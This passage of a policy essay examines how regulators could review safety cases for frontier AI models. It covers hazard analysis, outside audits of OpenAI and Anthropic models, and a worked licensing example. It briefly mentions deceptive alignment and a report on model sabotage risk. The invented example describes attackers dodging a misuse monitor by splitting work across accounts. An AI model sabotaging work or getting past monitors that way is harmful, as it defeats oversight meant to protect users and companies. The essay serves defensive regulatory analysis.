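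Her own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts with the harm to avoid and the people and equipment that control the system. For each instruction a controller can give, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, given when it shouldn't be, given too early or too late, or applied for too short or too long a time.

For a frontier model, one such instruction is the order to stop a training job. The order could be missing because the monitor saw nothing, it could stop the wrong job, or it could come too late. In OpenAI's September 2026 incident, it came more than two hours after monitoring had detected the violation. An analyst working through the list would have had to consider such a delay. An argument that monitoring detects violations could have left it out, because the monitoring did detect this one.

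Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took a similar view in 2025. He argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence and reporting risks. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is really objecting to "paper safety", the rubber-stamping that Haddon-Cave criticized, and that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk throughout development.

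Supporters of safety cases propose three main remedies for the bias. The author can record every doubt and show how it was answered. An independent team can look for faults. The diagram can also include counter-arguments, for which Goal Structuring Notation has had symbols since 2021.

Recording doubts takes little effort, but a safety case's authors may choose doubts they already know how to answer. Independent challengers are more likely to find the others, provided they have access, time and no reason to please the developer. QinetiQ was called the independent adviser but apparently did none of the checking. Counter-arguments in the diagram help only if someone who believes them wrote them.

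Leveson's approach is also limited, because a search for hazards produces only a list, which is not enough for an official to decide whether to approve the system. Someone still has to explain why the remaining hazards are acceptable, and that explanation is effectively a safety case. A regulator would do best to require the hazard search first and to reject any safety case that does not account for every hazard found.

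### Whether safety cases make anything safer

Even supporters such as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede that there is little evidence on whether safety cases work. Leveson complained in 2011 that most papers about safety cases gave opinions or instructions for writing them, without testing their effectiveness.

One of the better studies, *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2024), examined a British program in which clinical teams in hospitals wrote safety cases for particular kinds of care. It drew on 143 interviews and 13 completed safety cases. Writing the cases helped teams find hazards, including some previously hidden. It also took scarce time and skill, and front-line staff couldn't fix some of the problems they found. The study did not establish that fewer patients came to harm.

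It is difficult to tell from accident records whether safety cases improve safety. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. But responsibility for offshore safety had moved to a different agency in 1991, and new rules on fire and evacuation followed, so any improvement has several possible causes. Widespread use is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the method is popular. According to a 2014 source that Feakins and colleagues cite, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation.

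Researchers have also proposed ways to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these techniques in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results. Proponents had usually supported them with one worked example that gave a reasonable-looking answer. A regulator should therefore be wary of a developer that reports, say, 97 percent confidence in its own argument.

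The evidence supports using safety cases to find hazards and expose assumptions, but not treating a well-constructed case as proof that the system is safe.

### What safety engineers would change about AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" and some of the diagrams, but little of the practice behind them. None of the AI safety case work they list had gone through formal peer review.

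They mainly object that this work concentrates on the moment of release. A developer trains a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe because the tests found no serious enough problems. They write that an aircraft is safe because of the engineering decisions behind it, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

The process would start before training. The developer would list the hazards, eliminate those it can, reduce the others, and name someone who formally accepts the remaining risk. For biological weapons, it might begin by removing dangerous material from the training data. It cannot remove all of it, so it would also train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, it would add another safeguard and record what could still get through. The developer would track each hazard in a log until it retires the model. The example safety case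 covers weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. It has separate branches for development, release and the period after release.

This would give a reviewer more to examine, and it would catch problems that are expensive to fix later. The comparison with aircraft is less convincing, because engineers can calculate how much stronger a wing spar becomes when they thicken it. A reviewer can confirm that a developer filtered its training data but can't calculate what the model will still be able to do. The safety case therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model than an airliner's does on flight tests.

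Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how AI researchers construct their arguments. One published template puts the evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect them. A reviewer can check for this without special knowledge of AI. It is also difficult to decide what counts as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model pursuing a badly specified goal is a hazard from the start, or only once the damage might reach billions of dollars. The regulator would have to decide this before applications arrive, or each developer would choose its own list of hazards.

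Two of their objections seem too strong. First, they criticize Clymer and colleagues for suggesting that regulators could turn successful safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system. But British regulators have built up standards in this way, and they keep them flexible by letting operators depart from them with good reason.

They also object to the suggestion from Clymer and colleagues that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, arguing that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But the ministry rejected a different proposal with the same name. Haddon-Cave wanted the operator to write one document with a more skeptical title, whereas Clymer and colleagues suggest a second document that argues against approval. The ministry's decision is therefore little reason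 to reject their suggestion, which is one of the more promising answers to Leveson.

### Outside reviews of AI developers so far

A few developers have let outsiders examine their reasoning as well as their models. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download in August 2025, describes one such review with unusual precision. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate the worst that a malicious user might do. It then asked two research organizations, METR and SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received a draft paper, unpublished details of the training data and tests, and a one-hour question session with the people who did the work.

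The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including 9 of the highly urgent ones, by clarifying the paper, running new analyses or improving its reporting. The review had a real effect, but OpenAI decided which recommendations to follow, and it did not act on three of the highly urgent ones.

METR also examined GPT-5 before its release that month. It had access to the model, its written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about training. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the threats it considered, but that conclusion depended partly on statements from OpenAI that METR could not check. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

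In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users' work, together with a review by METR. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it had reservations about some of the supporting arguments. The review had no effect on the decision to release the model, because Anthropic had already released it in May.

These reviews have improved documents and tested arguments, but each time the developer controlled access and the timetable, and no reviewer could block a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern across the industry. Developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

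The paper proposes four levels of assurance, and the best current reviews reach the first. At the second, reviewers would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organization. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out a review at the third or fourth. A licensing agency would therefore have to back its reviews with legal penalties for false or incomplete statements.

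### A procedure for the reviewer

The experience of these reviewers and of British inspectors suggests a workable procedure. In this invented example, a developer wants to release a model that can write and run code and could help intruders break into company networks. The developer claims in its safety case that monitoring prevents this, because the monitor raised an alert in 196 of 200 simulated attacks, or 98 percent.

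| Step | What the reviewer does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim and setting | Rewrites the claim so that a result could contradict it, and lists where the model will run | "No more than 2 percent of attacks succeed"; the monitor does not run on a partner's cloud service |
| Attack the assumptions | Asks what must be true for the evidence to support the claim | An alert does not stop an attack |
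| Rerun key tests | Repeats the most important tests with new material | The monitor misses 45 of 100 attacks that use one method |
| Commission a rival case | Pays an independent team to argue for refusal | Blocked attackers return with new accounts within minutes |
| Record conditions | States what the developer must do and keep doing | Automatic suspension of accounts, and a new test |
| Name the changes that void approval | Lists events after which the license lapses | A new model version, monitor, tool or platform |

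The first step already narrows the application, because the developer planned to offer the model through both its own cloud service and a partner's but tested the monitor only on its own service. The developer has to either withdraw the partner's service from the application or provide separate evidence for it.

The second step weakens the safety case most, because the developer's own evidence contradicts its claim. The reviewer asks for the logs and finds that in 70 of the 196 detected attacks, the intruder had succeeded before anyone responded to the alert. If the four undetected attacks also succeeded, the total is 74 successful attacks out of 200, or 37 percent.

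The reviewer also notices that the four missed attacks all used the same method, which divides the work among several accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. Only 10 of the 200 simulated attacks used this method, so the monitor missed 40 percent of the attacks that did. Real attackers would favor the method once they knew of the weakness, so the reviewer concentrates the new tests on it. The monitor misses 45 of 100 attempts in these tests, which puts the true miss rate between about 35 and 55 percent.

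The team that writes the rival case needs the same access as the reviewer and should get the same fee whatever the outcome. The developer then answers each point in writing, for example by showing that it can recognize a returning attacker from payment details, and the reviewer records which answers are adequate. This process lets the reviewer hear the best case on each side, but it does not remove bias, because the rival team has an incentive to exaggerate.

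The reviewer refuses the application and explains what would change the decision. The developer would have to suspend accounts automatically, link related accounts, and face new attacks chosen by the reviewer. If about 150 attacks all failed, the 3/*n* rule would support an upper limit of 2 percent on the success rate for the kinds of attack tested.

If the developer passes, the license would specify the model, monitor, tools and platforms it covers. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. In this example, the license would lapse if the developer made the monitor less sensitive or if someone published a reliable way around it. A fixed expiry date would also be sensible, because nobody notices every change. ONR's ten-year period would be far too long for a model that may have a successor within weeks.

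Even without a design code, the reviewer could refuse this application because the developer's evidence did not support its claim. A sound argument would have been harder to judge. If only 1 percent of attacks had succeeded, the reviewer would still have had to know whether 2 percent was an acceptable limit, and checking the argument would not have shown that.

### Reaching the same verdict twice

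Two competent reviewers can disagree about whether the evidence supports the claim, or they can agree on that and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

A panel reduces the first kind of disagreement. If each reviewer independently reaches the right verdict 80 percent of the time, two reviewers will disagree in 32 percent of cases. The majority on a three-person panel will be right about 90 percent of the time, and two such panels will disagree in about 19 percent of cases. With five reviewers, the majority will be right about 94 percent of the time.

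These figures are too optimistic if every member reads the same file from the developer, since a test missing from the file would mislead them all. The agency could assign one member to look for evidence outside the file. It could also send a few applications to two panels each, without telling the panels, and publish how often they disagree. Regulators rarely measure their own consistency this way, but an agency without a code has more reason than most to do so.

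Published decisions help with both kinds of disagreement. Once the agency has accepted a limit of 2 percent for one coding model, it would need a reason to apply 5 percent to the next. In Britain, an operator that builds another copy of an approved reactor can generally use the earlier plant as a template without reopening settled arguments, though it must consider new experience. Precedents are less useful for AI, because new models are seldom copies and the important details are often confidential. An early mistake can also be repeated in later decisions. The agency should therefore publish its reasons with its decisions, so that a later panel can tell whether those reasons still apply.

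The burden of proof determines what happens when reviewers remain unsure. British law places it on the operator. In a prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work Act, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An applicant for an American reactor license also bears the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act would instead place the burden on the government when a developer contests an emergency order.

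The developer should bear the burden of proof for a license, because it has the best access to the evidence and gains from the release. Under that rule, the Fermi advisers' doubts would have been enough to justify refusal.

A developer that is refused a license would probably go to court. In the United States, judges usually ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, rather than deciding the technical questions again themselves. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. A refusal would have a reasonable chance of surviving if the agency identified the failed claim, the evidence against it and the developer's reply, but not if it said only that the panel was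 not persuaded.

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors in a reviewer's findings, but no undue influence over the conclusions. A licensing agency could send the developer its draft findings and allow two weeks for corrections.

The review would also need a stopping point, which a design code normally provides. The agency could set a date after which the panel may raise a new objection only if new evidence appears. A developer that had answered every recorded objection by then would be entitled to a decision, and the agency would have to give its reasons if it still refused a license.
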